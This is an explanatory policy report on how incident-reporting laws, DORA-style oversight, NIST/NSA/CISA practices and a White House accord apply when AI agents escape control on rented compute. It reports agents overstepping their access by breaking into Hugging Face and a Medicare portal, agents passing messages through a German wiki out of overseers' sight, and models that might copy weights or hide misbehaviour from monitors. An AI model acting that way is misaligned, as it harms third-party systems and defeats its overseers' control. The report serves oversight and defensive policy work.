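The AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that puts a model on the market, so C is a provider for the model it sells but not for the chips it rents to D. The Act's reporting deadline is vague, but a voluntary EU code of practice sets specific ones. Companies that signed it should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15.

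The state laws set a high bar for what counts as a reportable incident. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition. They conclude that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met that definition. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold.

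The state laws also differ in where they apply. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), RAISE covers models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit. D might therefore come under RAISE because one of its providers has a cluster in New York, though the duty would still fall on D rather than the provider.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in all three state laws. The blog post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* warned in July 2026 that the bill did not make this override depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the states could still be unable to enforce their own.

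Cybersecurity laws are more likely to apply to A, B and C. NIS2 expressly includes cloud companies and data centres. The EU's detailed rules treat a cloud outage as significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, and a successful intrusion as significant if it looks malicious and could cause severe disruption. Where appropriate, the company must also tell customers whose service is likely to be adversely affected. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, was meant to create the country's first mandatory reporting system across critical infrastructure, but it needs a final rule, which the government had postponed to May 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. A separate 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material to investors.

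Suppose D's agent finds a password at B and uses it to break into a customer's files at C, and all three companies operate in the EU. If the damage is serious enough, C must warn its national cybersecurity team within 24 hours. D may have to tell the AI Office, if it discovers what its agent did and concludes that the event counts as a serious incident. The two authorities could hold separate reports of the same event, one describing an unknown intruder and the other a misbehaving agent. B may have nothing to report, because its own service kept working, and none of the laws in the table requires it to warn C.

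Providers can volunteer information. SB 53 requires California to run a reporting channel that is open to the public as well as to developers, so B could use it. The law protects whistleblowers only if they work for developers, and B's engineers might want similar protection before reporting a major customer.

### Joint supervision of cloud companies under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025, is a working example of public authorities overseeing competing cloud companies. EU lawmakers were worried that many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so a failure at one supplier could disrupt payments or trading across Europe.

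The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many financial firms use a supplier, how important the work is and how easily the firms could switch. One of the three authorities becomes each critical supplier's lead overseer. Examination teams include staff from the EU authorities and national supervisors, and a joint network keeps the three lead overseers' methods consistent.

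The lead overseer can demand documents, open investigations and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The overseer can only recommend changes to the supplier's security, and the supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. If the answer is inadequate, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

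On 18 November 2025, after collecting lists of contracts from financial firms, the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. This came ten months after the law began to apply and left most of the examinations for 2026. The list is the clearest public result so far, but it isn't enough to judge whether joint oversight has made any of these companies more secure.

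Several features of DORA would suit AI compute. Competing suppliers answer to a public body, so Google doesn't have to show Microsoft its weaknesses, and the suppliers' fees pay for the oversight. DORA also requires financial firms' contracts to make suppliers help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. Contracts for important services must include inspection rights and an exit plan. D could ask A, B and C for the same terms without waiting for a law.

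DORA covers cloud companies only as suppliers to finance, so a cluster that Amazon rents to Anthropic is outside its purpose. It is also meant to protect customers from failures at the cloud company, whereas overseeing AI training requires some protection against the customer, whose agents may be the danger. A version for AI would need to specify when a provider must act against its customer and whom it must tell.

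### The ten US practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the most detailed official guidance on control incidents. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but the stated audience doesn't include compute providers. The main steps in the table come from the guidance and the summary in National Law Review. The last column is an inference about what a developer on rented machines would need.

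| Practice | Main steps | What the developer would need from a provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; restrict network connections; build fast ways to stop them | Network blocks and a way to isolate machines |
| 2. Readiness | Score severity, hold drills, assess risk before a run and open a channel for reports from outsiders | A named contact who joins the drills |
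| 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's limits; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside them | Host and network signals |
| 4. Protecting the monitors | Attack the monitors to test them; keep agents away from the logs | A copy of the logs that agents can't reach |
| 5. Evidence | Keep model weights, saved versions, network logs and actions that the controls rejected | Preservation of the provider's own logs |
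| 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke credentials they reached | Isolation of machines and an end to open sessions |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from clean copies; test that the new controls would have caught the incident | Clean machines and working network blocks |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify anyone whose systems the agents compromised; share timelines and transcripts | Help in finding which other tenants the agents reached |
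| 9. Government | Make the required reports, then share more voluntarily | Facts from the provider's records |
| 10. The public | Publish information where appropriate | Agreement on what to say about the provider |

The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. On a rented cluster, either could involve machines or storage that only the provider can fully inspect.

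Under the evidence practice, people should verify the main facts. If AI models help investigate another model, they should come from a different family, since a model from the same family might share its faults or tend to excuse them.

Recovery during training poses a problem that ordinary computer security doesn't have, because a model may learn to hide its misbehaviour if the developer trains it on examples of that misbehaviour or penalises whatever the monitors caught. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. A provider can't judge whether the model is ready to restart, though it can supply clean machines.

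#### Affected parties and infrastructure providers

The eighth practice comes closer than any other official US statement to a rule for joint response. Under this practice, developers should notify every party whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, even if that party wasn't the final target. In the July incident, this would have included Modal as well as Hugging Face. Developers should also give the affected party's responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with others in the supply chain, including infrastructure providers.

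If D followed this advice after an incident at B, it would notify B and any tenant its agents had reached, then share what it learned with A and C. But National Law Review's summary includes no deadline, and if D shared its findings only after a month's investigation, C would learn of a stolen password too late to cancel it. Urgent warnings therefore need separate rules from investigation findings. D could send the password's identifier and the time of the theft within the hour, and the explanation later.

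Information flows mostly from developers to others, though the second practice asks developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders, which B could use to alert D. OpenAI's failure to promptly tell the operator of a breached Australian Medicare portal shows that how reports are received also matters. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then e-mailed a general public inbox. Slow detection also contributed to the 84-day delay, since that month accounts for only part of it.

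Under the ninth practice, a developer first makes any reports the law requires, then voluntarily sends NIST and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses. The voluntary report should cover what the agents did without permission, why they did it, and which systems they damaged. The government could learn from these reports about near misses that mandatory reports would leave out, but only if developers chose to cooperate.

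The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the agencies' definitions also faults their list of monitoring layers, in TechRadar, for omitting identity systems, including the access tokens that let an agent act in other services. Those systems record logins in logs that the agents don't write. Cloud companies often run them, so his point also supports giving providers a larger role. He recommends keeping such logs for a long time, because several AI incidents took two months or more to surface. A provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would have no logs left from that time to share. The research grid's requirement to keep remote login records for six months would have been long enough for the Medicare breach.

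The guidance is voluntary and expressly isn't legal advice. National Law Review's summary nevertheless predicts that courts and insurers will use it as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. The summary also suggests that companies conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so they can keep some findings confidential in a lawsuit. This is sensible for one company but could slow the exchange of timelines and transcripts that the eighth practice recommends. D and its providers could reduce the conflict by agreeing beforehand on a short list of facts, such as addresses, account names and times, that security staff may always share.

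### What NIST's workshop asked of vendors

NIST's report on its May 2026 workshop deals more directly with suppliers. According to ExecutiveGov, participants wanted customers' contracts to include audit rights, incident notification clauses, clear communication channels and commitments to provide evidence. They also noted that buying through a reseller can limit the information available in an incident. If D rented C's machines through a reseller, D's contract might give it no right to ask C for logs.

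Participants had practical reasons for wanting these terms. An AI system may behave differently when investigators run it again under similar conditions, so they often can't reproduce an incident and need the original records. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use other tools and services. Responders may have to withdraw the agent's permissions everywhere, which requires cooperation from every company that granted them. But the records investigators need, such as prompts and outputs, can contain sensitive information, as MeriTalk reports, so contracts would have to specify who may read them and when they must be deleted.

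These were participants' suggestions, and NIST has set no deadlines for the guidance it plans to base on them. NIST also intends to examine how companies log and share information about AI incidents.

A separate NIST draft on AI data centre security treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but gives more guidance for operators, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Public comment closed on 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but purchasing rules made earlier NIST guidance compulsory for government suppliers. Such rules could also bind large compute providers that want federal contracts, without a new law.

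Contracts with compute providers matter even where the law regulates only developers. Nearly all the frontier AI frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* require security measures such as protecting model weights. A developer whose weights are on rented machines can't meet that requirement alone, so its contract with each provider has to secure enough protection and some proof that the protection works.

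### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public promise with no legal force, on 29 September 2026. According to Fischer and Presta, it commits the signatories to four layers of controls and audits. CNA (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for some of the work.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
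|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are missing, although they own three of the five largest AI data centres on Epoch AI's list. Those three sites together have about 2,500 megawatts of IT power, compared with about 1,900 for the other two, owned by SpaceX and Meta. Smaller cloud companies such as Nscale, which has a reported deal with Anthropic, are also missing.

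The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed the accord and are the main users of the three sites. Their controls should apply to their models wherever the models run. But the accord does not require Amazon to keep logs for Anthropic's auditor or to help stop an agent. Google and SpaceX signed as developers, which may not settle their duties as compute providers, since the December milestones concern the safety of models. None of those milestones requires a company to warn another signatory, a provider or a victim.

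An external auditor could still help by asking Anthropic how it would stop its agents at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, because Anthropic would then have to show working arrangements with all four. The accord lets the companies choose their auditors, so the effect depends largely on whether the auditors ask such questions and what the companies let them publish.

### From written duties to compliance

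The EU's AI Office is the first regulator to test a reporting duty after one of these incidents. It gained its enforcement powers over developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of these requests, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers can face a fine. The power to request information applies to companies that supply models, so the AI Office would normally have to ask D, not B, what happened on B's machines.

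OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that the AI Office is also investigating Anthropic, and that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. The attack did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and it may not have caused serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. A company could therefore report an incident to the EU and still maintain that it had no duty to.

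LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI's report to the EU might make the Act look much better than the state laws. That single report is weak evidence that the Act is better, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company reported an incident "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board between May and July. The Commission's spokesman didn't say when the report arrived, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

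At the end of November, no US federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts like the Hugging Face attack, according to Fischer and Presta. They add that the main federal law on hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it showed a need for better information-sharing requirements. In early 2025 the government dissolved the board that had investigated a major 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud e-mail. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate serious cyber and AI incidents but have no power to regulate.

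The history of banking, the model for know-your-customer checks, suggests how much enforcement matters. Egan and Heim write that from 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, and customers took more care to evade reporting.
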